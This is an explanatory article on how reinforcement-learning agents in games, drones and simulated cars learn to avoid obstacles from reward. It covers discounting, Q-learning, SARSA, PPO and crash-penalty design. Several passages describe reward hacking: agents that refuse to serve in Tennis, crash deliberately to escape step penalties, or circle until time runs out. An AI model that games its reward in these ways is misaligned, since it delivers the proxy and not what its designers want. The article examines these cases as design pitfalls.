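# How game-playing agents learn to avoid obstacles from reward, and what the design of the reward determines

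## What does a game-playing agent observe, do and receive?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error, without being given correct moves to copy. The program acts and receives a number, called the reward. Over many attempts, the training procedure makes the actions that lead to higher total reward more likely. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) lists among the method's results programs that beat top professionals at Go and poker, and controllers for high-altitude balloons and fusion reactors. Avoiding obstacles is a simpler skill, but a revealing one, because the program starts without any notion of an obstacle and has only the reward to learn from.

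### A car, two lanes and a barrier

In a simple example, a car drives along a straight two-lane road divided into cells. It starts in the left lane, four cells before a barrier that blocks that lane, and moves forward one cell per step. At each step, the program driving it chooses *stay* or *switch*. A switch takes two steps: the car straddles the line after the first and is in the other lane after the second, and the program's choice in between has no effect. The car crashes if any part of it is still in the left lane when it reaches the barrier, and otherwise it passes. To avoid a crash, the program must therefore begin the switch at least two cells before the barrier.

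*Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a textbook chapter by Sutton and Barto (2018), defines most of the standard terms. The *agent* is whatever chooses between stay and switch, and each choice is an *action*. The *environment* is everything else: the road, the barrier and the car. The car is included because Sutton and Barto treat anything the agent cannot change at will as part of the environment, even a robot's own motors and wheels. The code that computes the reward is also part of the environment. An agent may know exactly how that code works, but it can change the code's output only by acting.

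The *state* is the full situation. Here it consists of the distance to the barrier and the car's position across the road (left, right, or crossing in either direction), and ten such situations can arise before the run ends. The *observation* is the part of the state that reaches the agent. If the agent gets a still picture of the road from above, the picture may show a car straddling the line one cell from the barrier but not which way the car is moving, which determines whether it passes or crashes. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the usual simple remedy of showing the agent the last few pictures together ("frame stacking"). Two pictures are enough here, but frame stacking fails when the missing information appeared only before the earliest picture in the stack.

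A *policy* is the rule the agent uses to choose an action based on what it observes. It could be a lookup table for a road this small, but it is usually a neural network for a video game. The *reward* is the number the agent receives after each step: +1 for passing the barrier, −1 for crashing, and 0 for every other step. An *episode* is one run from the start to a pass or a crash, after which the environment returns the car to the start. Here are two episodes.

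| Step | Safe run | Reward | Crashed run | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 cells away, left lane: stay | 0 | 4 cells away, left lane: stay | 0 |
| 2 | 3 cells away, left lane: switch | 0 | 3 cells away, left lane: stay | 0 |
| 3 | 2 cells away, crossing to the right: stay | 0 | 2 cells away, left lane: stay | 0 |
| 4 | 1 cell away, right lane: stay | +1 | 1 cell away, left lane: switch | −1 |

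Training tries to raise the *return*, which is the sum of the rewards in an episode, usually with later rewards counting for less. The *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

With γ = 0.9, the safe run has a return of 0 + 0 + 0 + 0.9³ × 1 = 0.729, and the crashed run has a return of 0 + 0 + 0 + 0.9³ × (−1) = −0.729. In the table, the −1 comes right after a switch, but the mistake was the stay before it, which made the switch one step too late. The next section explains how learning updates link the penalty to that earlier choice.

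The discount factor, γ, changes what counts as good behaviour. At γ = 0, only the next reward matters. Stay and switch both bring 0 on the next step when the agent is two cells from the barrier, and both bring −1 when it is one cell away in the left lane, so an agent trained with γ = 0 would never have a reason to steer. With a higher γ, the agent takes later rewards into account but still favours reaching them sooner. In Murphy's example, with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it takes 15 steps to reach and 0.84 if it takes 17. Murphy also interprets 1 − γ as the chance that the game stops after any given step. If a step lasts a tenth of a second, γ = 0.95 then corresponds to a horizon of about two seconds, and the penalty for a crash four seconds away counts for roughly an eighth of its nominal size.

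Sutton and Barto set an exercise on the same point. A designer gives a maze robot a reward of +1 for escaping and 0 otherwise, applies no discount, and finds that the robot gets no better at escaping. The designer wanted it to escape quickly, but every escape has a return of exactly 1, however long it takes.

### The Markov decision process

Researchers write all of this down as a *Markov decision process*, or MDP. It consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, a set of possible rewards, a discount factor γ, and a function p that describes how the environment responds:

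p(s′, r | s, a) = Pr{Sₜ₊₁ = s′, Rₜ₊₁ = r | Sₜ = s, Aₜ = a}

p is the probability that the next state is s′ and the reward is r if the agent takes action a in state s. For any one state and action, these probabilities add up to 1. On the two-lane road, they are all 0 or 1. For example, if the car is two cells away in the left lane and switches lanes, it will always be one cell away and crossing to the right in the next state, and the reward will always be 0.

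The problem is less trivial if the road is icy and a switch fails to start one time in ten, leaving the car in its lane. From two cells away, switching now leads to a pass with probability 0.9 and to a crash with probability 0.1. Counted from that moment, the return is 0.9 for a pass and −0.9 for a crash, so the average is 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.72. This average is the *expected return*, which the agent should maximise. A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state, and the problem is to find the π with the highest expected G. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) sets the same problem for robots, with x for the state and u for the action.

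"Markov" means that the probabilities p depend only on the current state and action. Sutton and Barto treat this as a requirement on the state, which must include everything about the past that affects the future. The still picture of the straddling car doesn't meet this requirement because it doesn't show the car's direction of travel, which affects what happens next. When the agent sees less than the full state, the problem becomes a *partially observable* MDP. Solving these exactly is feasible only for small cases, so in practice designers stack frames or use a network with memory.

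The barrier has no symbol of its own. It enters through p, as a set of states from which certain actions lead to a reward of −1. The agent receives pictures and numbers, and neither contains the information that the thing ahead is solid or dangerous. For the agent, an obstacle is whatever lowers the return when it runs into it. If the designer swapped the two rewards, the same learner would learn from the same pictures to drive into the barrier. The agent can also learn to avoid a crash that carries no penalty. With 0 for a crash and +1 for a pass, the safe run still has the higher return, 0.729 against 0. *JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026) rebuilds a set of Atari games so that researchers can make such changes in a few lines of code, for instance turning a game's bonuses into penalties.

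### Why games

Reinforcement learning needs vast amounts of interaction, and *OpenApps* (2025) gives cost, safety and logistics as the reasons why collecting it in the real world is often infeasible. A real car could learn from crashing, for example, but replacing the cars would be expensive. Games, which *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026) calls the "fruit fly" of AI research, avoid most of these problems.

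The Arcade Learning Environment set the pattern for collections of games. Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2012), in *The Arcade Learning Environment*, built it around an emulator of the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977. Every part of the two-lane example has a counterpart there. The observation is one screen, 160 by 210 pixels. The actions are the 18 things a player can do with the joystick and its button. The reward is normally the change in the game's score since the previous frame, and an episode runs from a reset to the end of the game. The state is held in the console's 128 bytes of memory and a few registers. Bellemare and colleagues were surprised that agents that read the memory directly did not outperform those that worked from the screen. The memory evidently did not give those agents the state in a form they could readily use.

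The emulator appealed to researchers in large part because it was fast. The console produces 60 frames a second, and the emulator up to 6,000. In the original experiments, each training run lasted 5,000 episodes of up to five minutes of play, which could take more than 400 hours at the console's speed but about four at the emulator's top speed. Delfosse and colleagues have since reported at least a million steps per second on a single graphics processor, enough to train an agent on 100 million steps in under an hour.

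Games also keep score and restart on command, and the Atari emulator can save a position and return to it exactly. *DSLE* (2026), which turns boss fights from the game Dark Souls into a test for agents, attributes the reproducibility of such benchmarks to an interface that exposes state, rewards and resets. For Bellemare and colleagues, the Atari games also had a scientific advantage because independent developers wrote them for human players, so no researcher could have shaped the tasks to favor an algorithm. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) reported that the number of papers using the collection had "exploded", and Delfosse and colleagues still count it as the most-used benchmark in the field.

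### Score, reward and what the designer wants

A ready-made score is convenient, but it makes it easy to confuse the score on the screen, the reward the learner receives, and the designer's *true objective*, which is what the designer wants to happen.

Suppose the two-lane game displays 10 points for every cell driven. The safe run and the crashed run both end on 40. If the designer used those points as the reward, both runs would have the same return (34.39, at γ = 0.9), and the agent would have no reason to prefer either. The designer chooses the +1 and −1 rewards separately, in code, and the display need not reflect them.

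The reward can in turn fall short of the aim. Say the car carries passengers, and the designer would like an early, unhurried lane change. On the dry road the return is 0.729 whether the switch begins four, three or two cells from the barrier. A policy that always swerves at the last moment is, by this reward, perfect. (On ice it would do better to start earlier, because a failed switch would leave time for another try. But that is luck, as far as the passengers are concerned.)

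In early work on Atari games, Bellemare and colleagues found that none of their learning agents did as well in Tennis, Double Dunk and Journey Escape as a policy that did nothing. That policy never lost a point because it in effect refused to play. The researchers also gave the software an option to end an episode after a fixed number of frames, since an agent in Tennis could otherwise keep its score at zero forever by not serving. The reward in these games matches the score, but neither captures the aim of playing the game.

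More often the designer changes the reward on purpose. Dharna and colleagues point out that a game that teaches human players well does not necessarily give a learning program a useful signal. Researchers therefore add intermediate rewards for useful skills, which can let an agent learn a task it otherwise could not. These additions also replace the true objective with a *proxy reward*, which only approximates it. A later section covers *reward hacking*, in which an agent collects the proxy reward without achieving the true objective. Sutton and Barto advise that the reward should express "what you want achieved, not how you want it achieved." In their example, a chess agent rewarded for capturing pieces might learn to capture them even when doing so loses the game. Road driving has no built-in score, and *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) recommends that, before designers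 add hints to the reward, the return should if possible match the main metric they use to judge the finished policy.

### Trying things out

Even a well-chosen reward can't help an agent that never encounters it. If every run so far has ended in a crash from the left lane, the agent has no evidence that switching earlier would have earned more reward. It has to *explore*, which means trying actions with uncertain results, and also to *exploit*, which means taking the action that looks best so far. A simple compromise, known as ε-greedy, is to take the best-looking action most of the time and a random one with probability ε. With two actions and ε = 0.1, as in one of Murphy's examples, the agent takes the best-looking action 95% of the time. Exploration is easy on the two-lane road, where an agent that tosses a coin at every step gets past the barrier in three runs out of eight. It can be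 much harder in Atari games. Bellemare and colleagues noted that in Tennis an agent needs fairly elaborate play before it sees any positive reward, whereas very simple behaviour is enough to avoid the negative ones.

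## How does a penalty for crashing become steering around obstacles?

In the crashed run on the two-lane road, the mistake came one step before the action that brought the −1. Working out which earlier actions were responsible for a later reward is called *credit assignment*. Learners usually do this by predicting their future reward at every step and correcting each prediction with the help of the next one.

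### The Q-learning update

Christopher Watkins introduced the best-known method of this kind, Q-learning, in 1989. For every action a in every state s, the learner stores a number Q(s, a), its estimate of the action's *value*. This is the return the agent can expect if it takes a in s and chooses the best actions from then on. The numbers can all start at zero. After each step, the learner adjusts the one for the action just taken:

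Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward that followed the action, and s′ is the state the agent reached. The term max Q(s′, a′) is the largest stored number among the actions available in s′, so it is the current estimate of the best the agent can do from there. Multiplying by γ discounts that estimate for the delay of one step. Adding r gives the *target*, a second estimate of what action a was worth. The target uses slightly more information than the old estimate because it includes a reward the agent actually received. The bracket is the gap between the two estimates, and the learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the gap to close. If the step ended the episode, the target is r because no rewards follow.

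The formula covers only one step ahead, but a crash can still influence earlier choices because a change in the numbers for s′ also changes the target for any action that leads to s′.

This example uses the two-lane road with α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9. The agent always picks the action with the higher number and stays in its lane if there is a tie. The choice of action makes no difference when the agent is one cell from the barrier in the left lane, where a crash is certain, or halfway through switching lanes, so each of these situations needs only one number.

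In the first episode all the numbers are tied at 0, so the car drives straight on and crashes. The first three updates have a target of 0 and change nothing. The fourth has a target of −1 and moves the number for the last cell to 0 + 0.5 × (−1 − 0) = −0.5. The agent has learned only that the last cell of the left lane is bad, so it drives the same way in the second episode. This time, staying in the lane two cells out leads to a state worth −0.5, and the number for staying becomes 0 + 0.5 × (0.9 × (−0.5) − 0) = −0.225.

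In the third episode, when the agent is two cells from the barrier, staying has a value of −0.225, while switching, which it has never tried, still has a value of 0. So the agent switches, gets past the barrier and receives +1, which raises the value of the half-finished switch to 0.5. In the next episode, the value of the decision to switch rises by 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.225, and one episode later the value of the cell before it starts to rise too.

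| After episode | Left lane, 1 cell away | Stay, 2 cells away | Switch, 2 cells away | Halfway through the switch, 1 cell away | Stay, 3 cells away |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (crash) | −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 (crash) | −0.75 | −0.225 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 (pass) | −0.75 | −0.225 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 4 (pass) | −0.75 | −0.225 | 0.225 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 5 (pass) | −0.75 | −0.225 | 0.45 | 0.875 | 0.101 |
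| In the long run | −1 | −0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.81 |

In the long run, a swerve under way is worth 1, starting one two cells out is worth 0.9, and staying there is worth −0.9. These values assume that the agent occasionally tries each action at random. Otherwise the value of staying would remain at −0.225, which is wrong but low enough to keep the car out of the barrier. In general, Q-learning provably converges to the correct values if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace.

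The rightmost column never goes negative because the target for staying three cells out uses the better of the two numbers at two cells out, and one of those is always at least 0. So the penalty spreads back through situations where a crash is unavoidable, and stops at the first one where a crash can still be avoided. With a fast, heavy vehicle, a crash can become unavoidable long before it happens. If it became certain 20 steps ahead, this learner would need 21 crashes before the number for any avoidable mistake turned negative.

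### One cliff, two paths

Q-learning's target assumes that the agent will take the best-looking action next. An agent that is still exploring doesn't always do so. A close relative called SARSA (for state, action, reward, state, action) uses the action a′ that the agent really takes next:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Sutton and Barto compare Q-learning and SARSA on a grid with a cliff. The agent starts in the bottom left corner and has to reach the bottom right corner, and the ten squares in between are the cliff. The agent loses 1 point for an ordinary move and 100 for stepping off the cliff, which also sends it back to the start. There is no discount, and both agents act at random 10% of the time. Q-learning learns the shortest route, along the edge of the cliff, while SARSA learns a longer path through the upper part of the grid.

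The reason is that a small risk of falling adds up along the edge. One in four random actions points down, so an agent on an edge square has a 2.5% chance of falling at each step. Over ten such squares, the chance is about 22% and the average loss is more than 20 points, whereas a path one row higher is only two moves longer. SARSA's values include this risk. The action a′ in its target is sometimes a step off the cliff, and the −100 then lowers the value of having moved onto the edge. Q-learning also stores the −100 as the value of going down from an edge square, but the maximum excludes it as long as a better action is available. An edge square therefore ends up with the value it would have for an agent that never moves at random.

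UBC's *CPSC 422, Lecture 10* (2019) has a smaller example with six states, where the quick route to a reward of +10 runs past a penalty of −100. When the agent takes the action it rates best 80% of the time, Q-learning learns the quick route and SARSA learns the safer one.

The rewards are identical in each comparison, but the value of a state also depends on what the agent will do afterwards, and the two methods make different assumptions about that. Neither is clearly wrong. During training, the Q-learning agent collects less reward per episode because it keeps falling off. Once the designer turns exploration off, its path is better because SARSA's takes an unnecessary detour. If exploration fades out gradually during training, both methods end up on the edge. The methods differ only in how they treat the agent's own random actions. If gusts of wind pushed the agent instead, they would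 be part of the environment, and Q-learning would also keep its distance from the edge.

### Policy gradients and PPO

Q-learning stores values and derives the policy from them. A *policy gradient* method adjusts the policy itself. The policy's action probabilities, πθ(a | s), depend on adjustable parameters θ, usually the weights of a neural network. The agent plays for a while, drawing its actions from these probabilities, and the learner then changes θ so that actions that turned out well become more likely. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, give the most common estimate of the direction in which to change it:

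ĝ = average over the batch of [∇θ log πθ(aₜ | sₜ) × Âₜ]

The first factor is the direction in which to move the parameters to make the action aₜ more likely in the state sₜ. The second, Âₜ, measures how well the action turned out. The parameters move in that direction if Âₜ is positive and in the opposite direction if it is negative. Credit assignment is then the problem of choosing Âₜ well.

The simplest choice is the return from that step onwards. For the four actions of the crashed run, this gives −0.729, −0.81, −0.9 and −1, so all of them become less likely, including the harmless decision to stay in the lane four cells out. Successful runs also include that decision and make it more likely again. For harmless actions, these increases and decreases roughly cancel, but only after many runs.

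It is faster to compare what happened with what the learner expected. Let V(s) be the return expected from state s under the current policy. The *advantage* of an action is the amount by which it does better or worse than V(s). Over a single step, the estimate is

δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

Suppose the agent still tosses a coin at every step. One cell from the barrier in the left lane, V is −1 because a crash is certain. At two cells it is 0, because half the runs from there pass the barrier and half crash, and at three cells it also happens to be 0. In the crashed run, the decision to stay at three cells gets δ = 0, and the decision to stay at two cells gets 0.9 × (−1) − 0 = −0.9. The last action, which brought the −1, gets −1 − (−1) = 0 because the crash was already fully expected.

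How much less likely the mistake becomes depends on the learning rate and on how the policy computes its probabilities. A common method stores a preference number for each action and makes the action's probability proportional to e raised to that number (the *softmax* function). With two equal preferences and a learning rate of 0.5, one update on the −0.9 lowers the chance of staying at two cells from 50% to 39%.

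In practice V is itself learned, and early in training it is wrong. If it were 0 everywhere, δ would place all the blame on the last action, just as Q-learning did in its first episode. Schulman and colleagues therefore use *generalised advantage estimation*, which adds in the later errors with shrinking weights:

Âₜ = δₜ + (γλ)δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

The number λ ranges from 0, where the learner relies entirely on its predictions, to 1, where it relies on the rewards that actually followed. With typical settings of γ = 0.999 and λ = 0.95, an unexpected crash still counts for about a third of its full weight 20 steps earlier, so one crash can influence many steering decisions at once.

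*Proximal policy optimisation*, or PPO, is the version that most of the recent drone and driving projects described below use. It addresses a practical problem. Playing takes time, so designers would like to use each batch of play for several updates. But after a few updates the policy is no longer the one that produced the batch, and Schulman and colleagues found that continuing regardless often changed the policy destructively. PPO keeps track of the ratio ρ between an action's new probability and its old one, and maximises the average of

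min(ρÂ, clip(ρ, 0.8, 1.2) × Â)

where "clip" means that a ratio below 0.8 counts as 0.8 and one above 1.2 counts as 1.2. For the decision to stay at two cells, with Â = −0.9, the objective improves as the probability falls from 50% to 40%. Below 40% it is flat, and this batch gives no reason to go further. The next batch, which the agent plays with the new policy, can take the probability from 40% to 32%. If an update goes wrong and makes the mistake *more* likely, the minimum selects the unclipped term, and the correction applies in full.

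Schulman and colleagues tested the effect of the limit on seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. PPO averaged 0.82 with the limit. Without it, the average was −0.39, largely because PPO did far worse than the random policy on one task.

PPO is closer to SARSA than to Q-learning in how it treats safety margins. It evaluates the policy the agent is following, including its random actions, so an agent that still acts partly at random has a reason to stay away from edges. But unlike the agents on the cliff, a PPO agent can also learn to act less randomly.

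### From a table to a screen

Ten situations fit in a table. Atari screens don't, and an agent seldom sees exactly the same screen twice, so a number stored for one screen would be of almost no use for the next. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the table with a neural network, the *deep Q-network* or DQN. Its input is the last four frames of the game, in grey and reduced to 84 by 84 pixels. Its output is one Q-value for each action. The learning rule is still the Q-learning update, rewritten as an error for the network to reduce:

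(r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a))²

As before, the target is r alone when the game ends. The update now slightly shifts many network weights, which all screens share, instead of overwriting a single table entry.

Researchers already knew that Q-learning with a neural network could become unstable, because consecutive frames are nearly identical and the agent's behaviour determines what it sees next. If the best-looking action is to move left, most of the new data soon comes from the left side of the screen. Mnih and colleagues addressed this with *experience replay*, which stores the latest million frames of experience and trains the network on random samples of 32. Replay also speeds up credit assignment, because the learner can revisit the moments before an old crash once the values of later moments have changed. The penalty can then affect the values of earlier moments without another crash.

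The agent began by acting entirely at random, and the share of random actions fell to 10% over the first million of its 10 million training frames. Its reward was +1 when the score rose, −1 when it fell and 0 otherwise. Mnih and colleagues used the same network design for seven games, and it beat an expert human player in three of them. One was Enduro, a racing game in which the player must pass other cars. The network averaged 470 points there, against 368 for the human and 0 for random play. In Seaquest it averaged 1,705 against the human's 28,010. Mnih and colleagues attribute the gap to the need for a strategy that extends over a long time. Over shorter periods, though, the network's predictions in Seaquest rose well before the reward arrived. A plot shows the predicted value jumping when an enemy appears, peaking just before the agent's torpedo hits, and falling back once the enemy is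 gone.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that in the 2015 version, a single design exceeded human-level performance in 29 of 49 games. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) dates success in 57 games to 2020.

The shared weights also lead an agent to avoid obstacles that resemble the ones it has hit. The network's first layers consist of *filters*, small grids of weights that slide across the image and respond to a particular pattern wherever it appears. When a crash lowers the value of one screen, training changes the weights that responded to what was on it, which also lowers the value of other screens that those weights respond to. An agent that has hit a car on the left of the screen therefore tends to assign a lower value to screens with a similar car on the right, even though nothing in the network is labeled "car".

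*Understanding RL Vision* describes a direct test of this in CoinRun, a game in which a character runs and jumps through randomly generated levels, past enemies and buzzsaws, to reach a coin. The only reward is for getting the coin, so a buzzsaw matters only because it ends the attempt. After about two billion steps of PPO, the agent failed about one level in 200. The researchers found a feature that responded to buzzsaws and lowered the predicted value. When they edited the network's weights to block that feature, failures caused by buzzsaws rose from 0.37% to 12.76% of levels, and failures from other causes hardly changed. When they made the buzzsaws invisible to the unedited agent, failures rose to 32.20%, so the network must have had other ways of detecting buzzsaws.

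The same mechanism produces false alarms. The predicted chance of success once dropped from 94% to 85% for a single step because the network mistook the agent's crouching grey-blue figure for a buzzsaw.

How well the avoidance carries over to new levels depends on how varied the training levels are. In *Understanding RL Vision*, agents trained on 100 levels completed nearly all of those, but only 62% to 64% of new ones. Agents trained on 100,000 levels completed about 99% of new ones. The agents trained on fewer levels seem to have memorised how long each level lasts, using irrelevant background objects as cues.

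Atari games offer much less variety, which leaves agents less able to handle changes to a game. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) took agents trained on 17 Atari games and tested them on about 30 variations. Most were easier than the original, such as a version of Freeway in which a chicken has to cross a road where the cars stand still. Every type of agent did significantly worse across the variations as a whole. In Pong, the opponent's paddle follows the ball, so agents learn to locate the ball by looking at the paddle. They play worse when the paddle stops moving, even though they score highly in the original game.

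### Drones and cars

Physical drones now avoid obstacles with policies trained in simulation. *Vision-Guided Outdoor Flight and Obstacle Evasion via Reinforcement Learning* (Dutta, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes a network trained with PPO. The network receives depth images, in which each pixel gives a distance, and sends speed and turning commands 12 times a second. It has a form of memory, so it doesn't depend on a single image. In training, 150 simulated drones flew among pillars, panels and walls, and a flight counted as a crash if the drone came within 1.25 metres of an obstacle.

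At the end of a flight, the drone received 2.0 for reaching the goal, 0.08 for crashing, 0.16 for leaving the area or −1.0 for running out of time. It also received much smaller rewards and penalties at each step, including one for being within three metres of an obstacle. If the published crash value isn't missing a minus sign, the drone learned to avoid pillars mainly because crashing ended its chance of earning the 2.0, much like a car on a two-lane road that gets 0 for a crash and +1 for a pass.

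Dutta and colleagues ran 1,000 simulated flights at each of several speed limits. The drone reached the goal in 992 flights with a limit of 1 metre per second and in 878 with a limit of 6. Many of the failures happened in dead ends, because the policy's memory did not hold enough of the route for the drone to turn back and try another. Outdoors, with a limit of 3 metres per second, the policy succeeded in all 24 flights around pillars, flying a drone about ten times as heavy as the simulated one. The pillar layouts were simple, but the drone also had to cope with crosswinds and position errors of up to three metres.

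Faster flight leaves less time between seeing an obstacle and hitting it. Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *High-Speed Vision-Based Flight in Clutter with Safety-Shielded Reinforcement Learning*, also used PPO, and added a penalty that arrives before a crash. At each step, their code compares the speed at which the drone is approaching the nearest obstacle with the distance that remains beyond a safety margin:

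penalty if (rate of change of distance) + c × (distance − margin) < 0

With c = 1, for example, a drone three metres outside the margin could approach at up to 3 metres per second without losing reward. Above that speed, it would start to lose reward while it still had room to turn. A drone flying parallel to a wall loses no reward as long as it stays outside the margin. Zhang and colleagues tested each version of their system in 400 simulated flights per speed, in scenes new to the drone. All versions received a reward for progress along the shortest route and a penalty for collisions.

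| Success rate at a target speed of | 3 m/s | 5 m/s | 7 m/s | 9 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress reward and collision penalty | 62% | 68% | 56% | 44% |
| With the approach penalty added | 85% | 94% | 52% | 37% |
| With a safety filter in flight as well | 89% | 100% | 75% | 48% |

The approach penalty helped a great deal at 3 and 5 metres per second and slightly hurt at 7 and 9. Zhang and colleagues explain that at high speed the drone's momentum makes its safety very sensitive to small differences in control, which are hard to learn from reward alone. The safety filter in the last row is a separate, unlearned calculation that changes any command that would bring the drone too close to an obstacle. It changed commands at 13% of control steps in complex simulated scenes, so the 100% at 5 metres per second is not purely a result of reinforcement learning. In indoor flights with the complete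 system, ten for each combination of speed and layout, the drone always succeeded in the two easier layouts. In the two hardest, it succeeded nine and eight times out of ten at 7 metres per second.

Very small networks can steer around obstacles too. In *Rendering-Free Event Frame Simulation for Fast Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Robot Navigation* (2026), a drone using a 1.2-megabyte network that ran entirely on board completed 14 of 17 flights through three indoor obstacle courses without touching anything. Both crashes on the densest course happened in small, cluttered areas.

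For cars, the largest experiments use *self-play*, in which many copies of the policy share the road and learn to avoid one another. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained a policy on 1.6 billion kilometres of simulated driving, without recordings of human drivers, and report an average of 17.5 years of continuous simulated driving between incidents. Self-play includes dangerous moments that recordings rarely contain. In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026), a policy trained with self-play slows down and steers around a car that brakes to a stop ahead of it, a response that a policy trained only to imitate example driving never learned.

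Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, used PPO in a similar way on a map of Tartu, Estonia. The cars learned from the collision penalty to avoid each other, but they didn't learn the rule about who goes first. The reward included nothing about stop lines. In 63 constructed encounters at junctions, where two cars would have hit each other at constant speed, one car always gave way and there were no collisions. But the car on the main road gave way in 59% of cases, and hiding the stop lines from the policy changed who yielded in only one encounter.

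Sisask and colleagues also varied the penalty from car to car. A collision cost C × (1 + 0.1v), where v is the car's speed in metres per second and C is a number drawn at random between 0 and 1 for each car. All the cars used the same network, which received C as one of its inputs. Cars with C below 0.1 were involved in 49% of collisions, although only about 19% of all possible pairs of cars would include such a car. The other car's C made little difference, perhaps because a careful driver has limited ability to avoid a careless one. But raising penalties can make training unstable, as it did for PPO in the drone experiments in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

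## How large should a crash penalty be, and when is a limit better?

The simulated cars in Tartu that had the smallest collision penalties crashed most often. How much raising the penalty reduces crashes depends on what other rewards the agent can earn, how far ahead the crash is, and whether the agent has to move at all.

### The risk worth taking

Suppose an agent can squeeze through a closing gap or wait for a safer one. If it gets through, it earns an extra reward g for the time saved. If it crashes, it loses c and the episode ends. V is the return it can expect from the rest of the episode if it waits. If the chance of a crash is p, going for the gap is worth

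(1 − p)(g + V) − pc

on average, and this is more than V when

p < g / (g + V + c)

With g = 1 and V = 10, the break-even risk is 1/11, or 9.1%, if a crash carries no penalty. It is 8.3% with a penalty of 1 and 0.9% with a penalty of 100.

The penalty of 1 makes little difference because an agent that crashes already loses the 10 it would have earned afterwards. The formula adds V and c, so an agent with less to lose should take more risks. If V falls to 0 near the end of an episode, the break-even risk with a penalty of 1 rises from 8.3% to 50%. If there is also no penalty, any chance of getting through is worth taking.

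No finite penalty reduces the break-even risk to zero. To reduce it to one in a million in this example, c would have to be almost a million. The formula also covers only one decision. An agent that accepts a 0.9% risk at each of a hundred gaps has about a 60% chance of crashing at one of them.

A crash penalty's size matters only relative to the other rewards. Knox points out in *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems* that multiplying every reward by the same positive number leaves the best policies unchanged. Whether a penalty of 100 is harsh or lenient therefore depends on what the agent earns for everything else.

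### When crashing is the best option

Designers often subtract a little reward at every step to encourage the agent to finish quickly. Suppose the penalty is 1 per step and 5 for a crash, and reaching a goal 20 steps away earns 10. Without discounting, reaching the goal returns −20 + 10 = −10, while crashing into an obstacle one step away returns −1 − 5 = −6. The best policy is therefore to crash, because that ends the episode and avoids the remaining step penalties.

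A penalty above 9 would fix this case, but if the goal were 30 steps away, the penalty would have to exceed 19. With a penalty of 5, heading for the goal is better than crashing only when the goal is at most 15 steps away.

*Balancing Progress and Safety* (Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem on the road. When an obstacle blocks a car's path, a human driver would wait for as long as it stayed there. The agent loses reward for every moment without progress, so at some point it loses less by driving into the obstacle than by waiting. How soon that happens depends on the sizes of the two penalties. In one published reward for crossing intersections, the penalty is 0.05 per second for waiting and 10 for a collision, so 200 seconds of waiting would lose as much reward as a collision, but training episodes for that task lasted a minute at most.

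Abouelazm and colleagues think that adjusting the weights can reduce the problem without solving it, because a reward that penalises only the collision leaves the risky driving before it unpenalised. Their own reward adds a penalty for driving too close to other vehicles and obstacles. It also gives no penalty when an episode runs out of time, so that a car can wait its turn. At simulated intersections without traffic lights, collision rates were 21% lower on average than with the rewards they compared it with, though that figure reflects the whole redesign. *CaRL* (2025) similarly ends an episode without a penalty if the car has barely moved for 90 seconds, whereas a collision carries a penalty of 1.0.

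Step costs also show why adding a constant to every reward can change the task. If the designer adds 2 to each step in the example, every step earns 1 instead of costing 1. Finishing then returns 30 and crashing at once returns −4. But with a time limit of 100 steps, driving in circles until time runs out returns 100, so the best policy no longer crashes but never arrives. According to Knox, adding a constant is harmless if all possible runs from any given state have the same length. Most games don't meet this condition because a crash or a goal can end them early, but the two-lane road does, since every run there lasts four steps whether the car passes or crashes.

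The designer also has to decide how the learner should treat a time limit. Q-learning counts no future rewards after an episode ends, which is correct for a crash. But many time limits exist only to keep training runs short, and for those Knox advises including the value of the final state as usual. Otherwise, the learner would lower the value of a good position on the road just because time ran out there. *Generative Planning for Temporally Coordinated Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) includes this value in simulated driving.

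### Crashes in the distance

Discounting weakens a crash penalty's effect on the earlier decisions that could prevent the crash. With γ = 0.9, a penalty 50 steps ahead is multiplied by 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005. Suppose an action gives an immediate reward of 1 but leads to a certain crash 50 steps later, which brings a penalty of 100 and loses future rewards worth 10. The discounted loss is about 0.57, so the action is still worth taking. With γ = 0.99, the loss is about 67, and the action is worth taking only if the chance of the crash is below 1.5%.

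Knox recommends working out how long a reward takes to shrink to a small fraction of its value. These are the times for a driving simulator with ten steps per second:

| Discount factor | Time until 10% remains | Time until 1% remains |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.2 s | 4.4 s |
| 0.99 | 22.9 s | 45.8 s |
| 0.999 | 230 s | 460 s |

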